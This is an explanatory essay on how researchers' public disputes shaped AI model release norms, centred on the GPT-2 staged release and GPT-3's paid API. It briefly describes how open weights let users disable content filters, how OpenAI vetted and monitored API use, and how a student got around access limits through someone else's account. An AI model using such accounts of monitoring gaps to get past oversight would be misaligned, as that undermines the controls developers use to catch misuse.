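# How public disputes among AI researchers have shaped model release norms

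## Ways to release an AI model, and how to tell whether a norm has formed

A model release norm is a practice that AI developers expect one another to follow when releasing a new model, with some negative consequence for a developer that doesn't. It may concern who gets the model, how soon, with what documentation, or after which safety tests. Labs, rather than a standards body, developed these practices from one release to the next, often amid public criticism from other researchers.

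Public arguments about releasing models became a regular feature of AI research in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced the disagreement to three kinds of belief. People differ over whether misuse is a worse danger than a few rich labs holding all the power, whether withholding a model achieves anything if somebody else can build it, and whether far more dangerous systems are close enough that labs should practise caution now. The arguments are easy to document, but showing that they changed what labs do is much harder and depends on exactly what a lab can release or withhold.

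### What a lab can release

A trained model involves code, data and weights. The code sets out the structure of an artificial neural network and the procedure for training it. The data, such as text from the web, supplies the examples. Training runs the code over the data and adjusts the weights, which are numbers, sometimes billions of them, that determine how strongly the network's parts act on one another.

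The weights matter most in release decisions. Anyone who has them and a little code to run them can use the model, train it further on new data, or disable its content filters. Someone who has only the code and the data must repeat the training, which can take weeks and a great deal of money for a large model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options in six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed, since the public knew about it but could not use it. The fully open level included BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public under the name BigScience. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which distributes models through its platform.

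Staged release does not quite fit this order, because it describes when a lab gives access, not what kind. A lab can begin with a demo, for example, and later offer a download. Gating, which limits access to users who apply, identify themselves or accept terms, is possible at several levels, and Solaiman treats it as a separate choice. Whittlestone and Ovadya avoid the problem by separating what a lab releases, when, and to whom. The table lists the forms of release that give outsiders some access.

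| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted demo | Type a request into a web page or chat app and see the result | Yes, by closing the page |
| API access (a channel through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers) | Build products and run experiments on the model; sometimes adjust it within limits | Yes; the developer can also monitor use and cut off single users |
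| Gated weights | Download, run and alter the model once approved | Only for people who have not yet downloaded it |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model without asking anyone | No |
| Full publication | All of that, and also study the training data and rebuild the model | No |

In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) used the term "access ratchet" to describe how access can be widened but not narrowed again. Gating weights is less secure than the application process may make it seem, because an approved user can send the file to a colleague. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but not one to rely on.

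A release that nobody can reverse may still reach few people at first. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked out that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips to run even in compressed form, at roughly $25,000 each. The barrier is lower for smaller models, and small ones derived from the Chinese lab DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer.

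The difference in reversibility also affects what a public dispute can achieve. Critics can persuade a lab to change a model it offers through an API, but a lab that has released a model's weights can't undo the release even if it agrees with its critics. Any effect of their criticism will show only in the lab's later releases.

Labs publish documents along with their models, and these have also been disputed. A model card describes how a developer made a model, what its limits are and how it performed in tests. A system card describes a whole product, including the filters and other parts around the model, and usually covers safety in more depth. Solaiman found in 2023 that many companies' releases came with such a document, although nobody enforced the practice. That is impressive for a voluntary practice, but a short model card takes little work to write, so the spread of model cards alone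 is weak evidence that labs would keep publishing them if a rival were about to launch first.

### The default before 2019

Before GPT-2, AI researchers were mostly expected to share their work openly. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in and around AI research, describes the usual practice. Researchers trained a model, wrote a short conference paper about it and put their code on a public site such as GitHub. If training was too expensive for others to repeat, colleagues generally expected them to release the weights as well. The practice took no particular account of risks to society, and Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to change it because of such risks.

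Researchers gave two main reasons for sharing code and weights. The first was that others could check their work. Code shows what an experimenter did, and weights let others confirm that a model performs as its makers claim. Many published results were hard to reproduce. When a researcher named Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers, 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, although authors with sound results may have been more willing to help.

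The other reason was that sharing spreads the benefits of research and lets people build on each other's work. Many researchers felt so strongly about this that in 2018 they protested against a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because readers would have to pay for it.

Researchers met this expectation less often than its reputation suggests. Fewer than half the papers at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, the field's most prestigious, came with code. The share rose to 74.4% in 2019, after the organisers said they expected, but did not require, code with papers that presented experiments on a new algorithm. Pineau and colleagues, who ran that programme, heard objections that some data is confidential, some software is proprietary, and some experiments need more computing power than any reviewer has. Big companies kept certain datasets private. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that few labs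 always published a complete, runnable system, and that their reasons for not doing so were often practical or commercial and unrelated to safety.

So researchers were expected to be open by default and were rewarded for it, but they were seldom penalized for leaving something out. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023) found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently came with open code, and that the share of papers with code at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021.

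More recently the rise has stalled. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, had a language model inspect the repositories behind papers at five leading conferences. By their counts, 38% of NeurIPS papers had usable code in 2021, 51% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The share with weights rose from 14% to 21%, then fell to 17%. The code figures are much lower than the 74.4% for 2019 partly because they exclude links to dead or empty repositories. They report a marked fall in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025, but their numbers for ICML are nearly flat. Academic openness has therefore weakened a little, but less than openness among the companies with the most capable models.

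### Five tests for a norm

A practice is a norm when each lab believes the others expect it to comply, and complies partly for that reason even when doing so is against its own interest. A practice can be common without being a norm, since labs may all follow it because it is cheap or because customers like it, and drop it once it becomes a nuisance.

Scholars of international relations have worked on a similar problem for decades, since states also make rules with no authority above them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a well-known account, describes a norm as emerging, then spreading in a cascade, and finally being taken for granted by its followers. Scholars have not agreed on one measure of a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) lists legal standing, compliance, implementation, and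 agreement with the norm among the measures in use, and notes that scholars who use different measures often reach competing conclusions. Five simpler tests are enough for AI releases, where the actors are few and the record is short.

The best evidence that a dispute changed how a lab releases models is the lab's own statement that it acted on a criticism, or an insider's account of the decision. Timing alone is weaker evidence, because a lab that makes a change a week or two after a dispute may have already planned it.

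Did the lab do the same at its next release? If it did not, the dispute produced a reaction and nothing more.

One sign that a norm has formed is that rivals adopt the practice, including rivals nobody had criticized. Finnemore and Sikkink call this stage the cascade. Release norms are most fragile at this stage because a lab that ignores an agreement to hold back can gain a competitive edge over labs that keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem.

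Following a release practice is very weak evidence of a norm unless developers kept to it when they had a strong reason not to, for instance when a safety test would have delayed a launch while a competitor was taking customers.

The final question is whether a lab that broke the practice lost anything as a result, such as staff, customers or standing among researchers. Angry posts that the lab can safely ignore hardly count. What the dispute is about also matters. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms tend to weaken when challengers deny their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is over how to apply them, provided it does not become permanent. Critics who complain that a lab published its safety results three weeks late still assume that labs have a duty to publish them. A lab that denies having any such duty is a more serious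 threat to the practice.

A legislature may later write a norm into law. That usually makes the practice harder to abandon, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the norm still exists, since a lab may comply with a statute without caring what other labs expect. If most labs had the practice before lawmakers acted, the law probably recorded a norm, but if they adopted it only when the law was coming, the law is the better explanation.

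### Other explanations, and the disputes nobody remembers

Even a change that comes straight after a public dispute may have another cause. Competition can lead a lab to keep its methods secret, or to give weights away to undercut a rival that charges. The cost of replication determines whether holding a model back has any effect. Pineau and colleagues point out that other groups had rebuilt both AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the language model BERT within months of their release. Very few groups, however, can afford to copy a model that costs millions to train. Companies seeking revenue have a reason to prefer API access, because they can charge for each request but cannot easily charge for a file that anyone may copy. An incident, such as a leak or a crime committed with a model, may alarm a lab that had ignored its critics. A law, or the prospect of one, can cause every lab to change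 its practices at once.

These causes are hard to separate. Solaiman's timeline of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows language models becoming more closed after GPT-2, especially large ones from large companies. Caution learned from the GPT-2 affair and the rising value of models would explain this trend equally well. The two explanations lead to different predictions only in particular cases, such as when a lab restricts a model it has no plan to sell, or publishes an embarrassing test result that no law requires it to disclose.

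The surviving record is also lopsided because people remember and write about disputes that ended in a withdrawal or a new policy, and mostly forget complaints that a lab ignored. A list of famous disputes will therefore make public criticism look more effective than it is. Interviews only partly correct this. Shevlane found many interviewees by emailing conference-paper authors in bulk; most never answered, and Shevlane suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publication. There is an opposite bias too, because an objection that succeeds in a private meeting never becomes a public dispute. Neither gap can be filled completely, so the known cases can show that criticism sometimes worked, and roughly how, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

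### The tests on an invented case

Suppose a lab called Larch puts the weights of a voice-cloning model online. Researchers protest that anyone can now fake a stranger's voice. Three weeks later Larch moves the weights behind an application form, although copies already downloaded stay in circulation. Its announcement links to two of the critics' posts, which documents a connection between the protest and the change. But Larch had told investors a month earlier that it would start charging for voices, so revenue probably explains part of the change.

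The next year Larch gates its new model too. A competitor, Birch, does the same with its first voice model, though nobody had criticised Birch. The practice now meets the tests of repetition and adoption, and a norm seems to be forming. Then a third lab, Rowan, posts an equally good model for anyone to download. Hardly anyone objects, Rowan wins customers, and within two months Larch and Birch have scrapped their forms.

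The critics probably influenced Larch for two releases, but no norm formed. The practice ended as soon as it began to lose labs business, and the lab that broke it faced no penalty. If Larch and Birch had kept their application forms despite losing business, and researchers had refused to work with Rowan, we would conclude that a norm had formed. If a law had required the forms before Birch's launch, Birch's use of one would be evidence only of legal compliance.

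## 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and researchers object

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI had trained the language model on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, the model could write several more paragraphs, and its better samples read like real news stories. OpenAI said it was withholding the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

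Shevlane reconstructed the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff. They tried out the model during 2018, and a senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people asking that OpenAI not release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the new year, Cameron used the model to generate fake stories about Brexit and shared samples with colleagues, who grew more alarmed. Staff also wanted to set an example, because they expected much more capable models within a few years and thought researchers should get used to withholding some before it mattered. In January, Google researchers described a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron assumed that Google would play down the risks, and OpenAI decided to raise them first.

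### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no date for releasing the other three versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models gradually to give people time to study each model and prepare for the next. The table gives each model's size in parameters (individual weights).

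| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a simple program for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template contract for sharing models with other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A final report and a better detector |

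Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, mainly on websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says some people discussed misuse after the February announcement and attributes this to the press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to understand little about the technology. Others later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had started writing the code.

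This kind of monitoring can catch amateurs and perhaps small-time spammers, but it is unlikely to catch an intelligence service, which has no reason to plan on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and they also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse was therefore almost no evidence about the most capable abusers, although it was good evidence about the least capable.

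OpenAI also gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions under contract. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people fake newspaper stories picked from the model's more readable output. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible, compared with around 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text reflecting each ideology. Groups at the universities of Texas and Oregon studied detection and bias.

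Several of these findings were reasons for more caution. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Its best detector in November reached about 95% on text from the largest model, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Solaiman and colleagues cited the minimal evidence of misuse and the many benign applications, such as code completion. They also conceded that withholding a model no longer protected much once its method was public, since motivated people could rebuild it. Some people had done so by November, and Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release. These copies may explain the final release just as well as the monitoring does.

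### Was GPT-2 new enough to withhold?

Many specialists objected that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, wrote on the blog *Approximately Correct* that it was the kind of good mainstream work that any of dozens of strong labs might produce within a month or two. If other labs could match GPT-2 that quickly, withholding it would achieve nothing.

Part of this argument was about perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each correct next word in a text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 18 equally likely words, so lower is better. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had improved on the previous best perplexity for a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8.

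Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), the fullest published case for OpenAI's decision. Perplexity on the Wikipedia test had fallen only from 18.3 to 17.48, but the earlier model had been trained specifically for that test and GPT-2 had not. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to use the broad context of a passage to guess its next word, the best perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6. The LAMBADA result is more relevant to misuse because writing a fake article requires keeping track of a long passage. Lipton also thought that GPT-2's samples were more coherent than earlier ones.

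The two sides disagreed mainly about whether an improvement that came from more data and computing counted as a breakthrough, and less about how well GPT-2 performed. A model can be useful for propaganda whether or not its algorithm is original. But the critics were right that known methods are easy to copy. Zelikman also expected someone to publish a copy within months.

Others doubted the quality of the text. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, pointed out in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI had picked its best samples, including a story about English-speaking unicorns that had four horns in one sentence and apparently one in another. Zhang later added a correction after one of GPT-2's creators explained that the essay had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The correct set was much closer in quality to the samples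 OpenAI had chosen.

### Publicity, and who saw the model first

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the announcement fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the lab was worried about impersonation and fake news. Lipton thought both sides might be right, because OpenAI's staff did often talk about misuse, but the lab also had a habit of winning press coverage for immature work by stressing safety.

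The timing made people more suspicious, because OpenAI was about to turn from a nonprofit into a company that could raise money from investors. There was also professional resentment. Shevlane found that academics already thought corporate labs got too much credit for their papers, and a lab that calls its own model dangerous usually implies that the model is impressive.

Shevlane's interviews support part of the charge. OpenAI's staff wanted attention, since they meant the decision to be symbolic and hoped to frame the debate before Google could. But they also described worrying about the model in private for months, and OpenAI had no commercial product to promote until it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. The staff had a reputation to defend, so their recollections can't settle what motivated them.

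In February the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while researchers had only the smallest, which made it hard for anyone to check the frightening headlines that followed. It said OpenAI had listed general risks without anything like a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has had time to fix it. No company could issue a fix for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

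In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with computer security. Security researchers who publish a flaw without warning leave everyone exposed, and Howard did not want publishing without warning to become normal in AI.

EFF asked OpenAI to give academics the full model, and Zhang asked it to commit to a release date. In May OpenAI partly met these requests by announcing staged release and research partnerships, but it never set a firm date and formed partnerships with only four groups. The evidence that the critics prompted these changes is mostly timing. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, had already said in February that the lab was considering a partnership scheme, according to VentureBeat.

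### Did withholding the model block defences?

The objection with the most practical consequences was that researchers needed the full model to work out how to detect its output. Anandkumar argued that withholding it would hurt students and poorly funded academics but do little to stop malicious groups from rebuilding it. Howard estimated that renting ten servers with eight chips each for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but most of the people who might build defences could not. Howard still declined to take a side, because release would bring misuse sooner and withholding would leave people less prepared for it.

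Zhang also argued more broadly for release, on the grounds that a deceptive technology loses most of its power when people know it exists. Access to a physically destructive technology, such as a nuclear weapon, has to be restricted because knowing about it doesn't protect anyone. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage, even though anyone can use it, because everyone has heard of it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against GPT-2 was to make it familiar, but allowed that a short delay might sometimes be sensible.

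Zelikman replied that photographs usually support a claim made in words, and that people communicate almost everything in words. Someone with GPT-2 could flood a forum with short, varied comments in favour of any cause, making it look as if the public agreed. Readers who knew about this still couldn't tell which comments were real. They could demand that everyone prove their identity, or listen only to people they already trusted, but either response would spoil much of what makes the internet useful. Zelikman favoured lending the model to nonprofit institutions under contract for specific research projects.

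OpenAI's own experiments weakened the case for full release, though they did not refute it. Solaiman and colleagues built their best detector on RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's output. It beat detectors of similar size built from GPT-2 itself. Defenders could therefore build a useful detector from samples alone, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May. But an attacker could fine-tune the model first, and when OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from about 84% to 76%. Outsiders who wanted to study fine-tuned versions of the largest model needed its weights.

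The dispute was also about who was qualified to judge the danger. Many AI researchers told Shevlane that the way to learn a model's risks is to let as many AI researchers as possible experiment on it. An OpenAI employee replied that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how, say, a government in East Africa might fall to a disinformation campaign. That is a fair point about expertise, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave access to so few researchers of any kind.

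### The copies

Researchers who could not get GPT-2 began to build their own models. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, had looked into OpenAI's partnership scheme, but OpenAI offered a restricted demo of one of the middle-sized versions, which they considered useless for their research. Instead, they spent about two months building Grover, a family of similar models trained on news articles.

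Users could give Grover a headline and a web address, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. In late May, Zellers and colleagues reported that people found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. They also reported that a detector based on Grover could identify Grover's own articles 92% of the time, and argued that this was a reason to release such models. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that defences can fail.

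Zellers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2 but held back the largest Grover model anyway, telling Shevlane that immediate release might annoy colleagues who considered such models dangerous. The precaution was not very secure. When researchers asked for the weights by email, Zellers searched for their names on Google and then sent the files. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. In September, when several comparable models were already public, the team released the largest Grover model.

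In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had never worked with this type of model before. The project took him about 200 hours and used computing that Google provided free, which he valued at around $43,000. He considered himself a hacker and suspected that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that OpenAI had made copying GPT-2 more attractive by making it seem forbidden.

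Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. They gave him more detail about possible misuse, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea, but he was still inclined to publish his model. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris did not think GPT-2 would do much harm, but he cared about the precedent. He argued that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that labs would need to be able to delay a release without others mocking or undercutting them. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private.

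Leahy's decision is the clearest case in the episode of an argument about norms changing a release decision, since he gave that argument as his reason. But he gave up little by withholding the model. He admitted in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2, so few people would have had much use for it.

On 20 August, OpenAI said that coordination was "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released one called OpenGPT-2. It generally scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 and above the second largest. The students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access. They had emailed some of its creators for technical advice and received no reply, but had not spoken to OpenAI's policy staff.

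In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which at 1.6 billion parameters was slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could tell it what kind of text to write, such as a post in the style of a conspiracy-theory forum. Some researchers had cited GPT-2's lack of such control as a reason not to fear it. Salesforce's researchers defended the release partly by arguing that it would let others reproduce their results and build defences. They also argued that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves, and that a model's effects depend mostly on what other people later do with it. As evidence, they noted that training GPT-2 cost an estimated $250,000, whereas fine-tuning a related model for a new task could cost $3.

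Staff at OpenAI agreed that training a model is expensive and adapting a finished one is almost free, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that these costs make the lab that trains a model one of the few organisations that can influence its use, and that the lab loses this influence by publishing the weights. This seems the better conclusion for a model that few others can afford to train, but GPT-2 was a poor example of such a model.

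### Free computing from Google

Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers's team and Salesforce all used Google's cloud computers. Google designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, which competed with NVIDIA's. Code for training a large model has to suit the chip it runs on, so researchers who copied or extended a TPU project would probably stay with TPUs, and companies that did so would have to pay to use them. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was very good marketing for Google's chips.

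Google's research-cloud team helped both Leahy and the Brown students. Leahy had almost given up because his machines lacked the memory for such a large model. When the team wrote to ask how he was getting on, he mentioned the problem, and they offered him a far more powerful system. The Brown students reached the team through a contact at their university. The team was happy to help them too but, after the attention Leahy had attracted, asked them to release their model quietly.

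The students used about $500,000 worth of computing. They considered most of it wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could copy GPT-2 for less than $10,000. A company could easily afford that, but most students would still need a sponsor, and Google had commercial reasons to be one.

Shevlane estimated that staged release kept malicious users from getting a model comparable to the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. Grover appeared nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement and CTRL seven months after, which fits that estimate. OpenAI waited nine months to release the full model, but the availability of comparable models made the last two or three months largely pointless. Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, because OpenAI found little misuse of the versions it released.

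### The labs that waited

Several organisations followed OpenAI's lead even though they could have published larger models. Their reasons varied, and some are known only at second hand.

| Organisation | What it held back | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A larger GPT-2-style model (May 2019) | It had borrowed heavily from GPT-2, so releasing first would be unfair (an employee) |
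| AI21 Labs, an Israeli company | Any version larger than 345 million parameters (summer 2019) | Respect for colleagues at OpenAI, though it thought they overstated the risk (the company) |
| NVIDIA | The weights of Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters (August 2019) | Fear of bad press (Cameron of OpenAI) |
| Google | The weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot (January 2020) | Unsolved problems of safety and bias (the company) |
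| Microsoft | The weights of Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters (February 2020) | Concern about the risks of generated text (Cameron of OpenAI) |

In the table, only Google and Microsoft appear to have acted because they thought their models might do harm, and the evidence for Microsoft is a statement by an OpenAI employee. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind the Google, Microsoft and Facebook projects. Facebook also withheld two models. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, came from a study with Harvard of machine-written text. The other was Pluribus, a program that could beat expert poker players, which Facebook reportedly withheld because people might use it to cheat online.

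Hugging Face and AI21 acted out of consideration for colleagues, which is closer to a norm than fear of bad headlines is. A company that mainly fears the press has no reason to hold back once journalists lose interest. But courtesy required little sacrifice in this case. Hugging Face's staff assumed that OpenAI would soon release the full model anyway. NVIDIA published Megatron's training code, which helped it sell chips, but had much less to gain from releasing the weights.

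Large companies could also enforce a decision to wait, because their researchers had to submit papers for internal review and managers could block publication. They employed lawyers, policy specialists and press officers to consider such decisions, and Cameron was in touch with a similar team at Microsoft. Universities have little such power over their staff and students. Salesforce, however, had an ethics team and still chose to publish.

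Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, was optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), she called OpenAI a norm entrepreneur, someone who promotes a new standard of behaviour in the hope that others will adopt it, and gave Hugging Face, AI21, Grover's creators and Leahy as examples of its influence. She also saw that a lab could use safety as a pretext for keeping commercially valuable work secret, so she proposed that labs explain what a model can do and why they are withholding it, which would let others criticise weak excuses.

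Researchers were still divided when OpenAI published its August report. Cohen, of the Brown team, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought a staged release was of little use for something so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, liked the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

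Huyen was partly right about the precedent. OpenAI staged a release again in 2021 with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and learned that people were using it to guide image generators, which had not been high on OpenAI's list of concerns. Staged release therefore lasted at OpenAI and spread for a while to labs that nobody had criticised. But neither Salesforce nor the Brown students seem to have suffered for ignoring the practice, and the labs that did wait gave up very little.

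### The search for common rules

OpenAI had said in February that it wanted researchers to discuss publication norms. In March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Researchers and corporate managers debated whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publishing them, but did not agree. A member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane in an interview that one guest, a leader at a major corporate lab who had recently designed its review process, left wanting to look into adding such a check. It is not known whether the lab did so.

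In June OpenAI and the Partnership on AI began a project on publication norms, which produced a list of questions for researchers to consider before a release. One was why they might regret the publication a year later. Salesforce used a version of the list before it released CTRL, and presented its consultation with the Partnership as an alternative to governing itself.

Salesforce's researchers answered questions about releasing CTRL in private with the company's ethics team, and sent the Partnership on AI only a summary of their conclusions. Shevlane asked to see the answers and was told they were confidential. The Partnership's staff had not recommended releasing CTRL and did not think it was their place to do so. None of its member organisations took part, and the staff had to ask Salesforce to make that clearer in its paper. Answering the questions may have made the researchers think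 harder, but outsiders could not tell, and nothing in the process could have stopped the release.

The most vocal people in the GPT-2 dispute may not have been typical of AI researchers. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. They contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

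Of these respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it greater priority. When asked what researchers must share every time, 84% chose a general description of their methods, but only 22% chose the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share code, data and models. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

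This evidence suggests that OpenAI had broken with a custom that most researchers liked but few considered a duty, which may help explain why it suffered so little for it. Researchers can also easily support review in a survey, where doing so doesn't delay anyone's paper. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records, so the results may not reflect the views of those who ran the big labs. Zhang and colleagues asked about publication about seven months into the dispute, and their figures can't show whether GPT-2 had changed anyone's mind.

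## 2020–2021: Paid access, impact statements and the dispute at Google

By early 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could give it a new task by typing a few examples. If they typed some English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, GPT-3 would try to translate it. In June OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected users through an API, the company's first commercial product, and kept the weights on its own servers.

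### Why OpenAI chose an API

According to Shevlane's interviews, OpenAI's staff built the API around January 2020 so that more of their colleagues could experiment with the model, not as a safety measure. Cameron, the senior employee who had tried out GPT-2 on fake news, recalled that people soon thought it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said a product would help that relationship.

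The researchers who built GPT-3 wanted to attract as little attention as possible because they worried about speeding up progress towards more dangerous AI. They delayed their paper, filled it with graphs and analysis, and published it in May without a blog post. It drew little attention until July, when early users of the API posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software and Google searches for its name rose sharply.

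OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have used the weights. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse, which it had found hard to prevent with GPT-2 once that model was public. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the change less kindly, noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

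Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". The API helped with two problems from 2019, when OpenAI could not let outsiders study the full model without trusting them with a copy and could not stop misuse after the final release.

Robin's statement is good evidence that the earlier dispute mattered, but it better explains why people who worried about misuse liked the API than why OpenAI built it. Cameron describes a research tool that became a product. Shevlane does not claim that OpenAI planned the API as a way of governing AI, and suspects that OpenAI would have withheld GPT-3's weights for a long time even without a product. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI built a business because it needed money, and that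 its experience with GPT-2 shaped the rules it imposed on customers. OpenAI (2024) still gave both motives when it described the decision to a US government agency.

### What OpenAI could control

Developers had to submit any product built on GPT-3 to OpenAI for approval before launch. Staff asked who would use the product, how risky it was, and how freely people could generate text with it. OpenAI would not approve a product that only passed on full access to the model. It also barred political uses, automatic posting on social media, and use in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. Its staff sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried to misuse the product.

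After launch, OpenAI used software, including a program that recognised political text, to look for forbidden uses. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to check. In April OpenAI's monitoring found that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players complained about their privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop".

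The monitoring had an obvious gap, which was that OpenAI could not see where people posted GPT-3's output. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a PhD student with access to run prompts for him, and for two weeks he posted GPT-3's self-help articles online as if a person had written them. One became the top post on Hacker News, a technology forum. Nothing in the articles looked like misuse, and OpenAI did not intervene.

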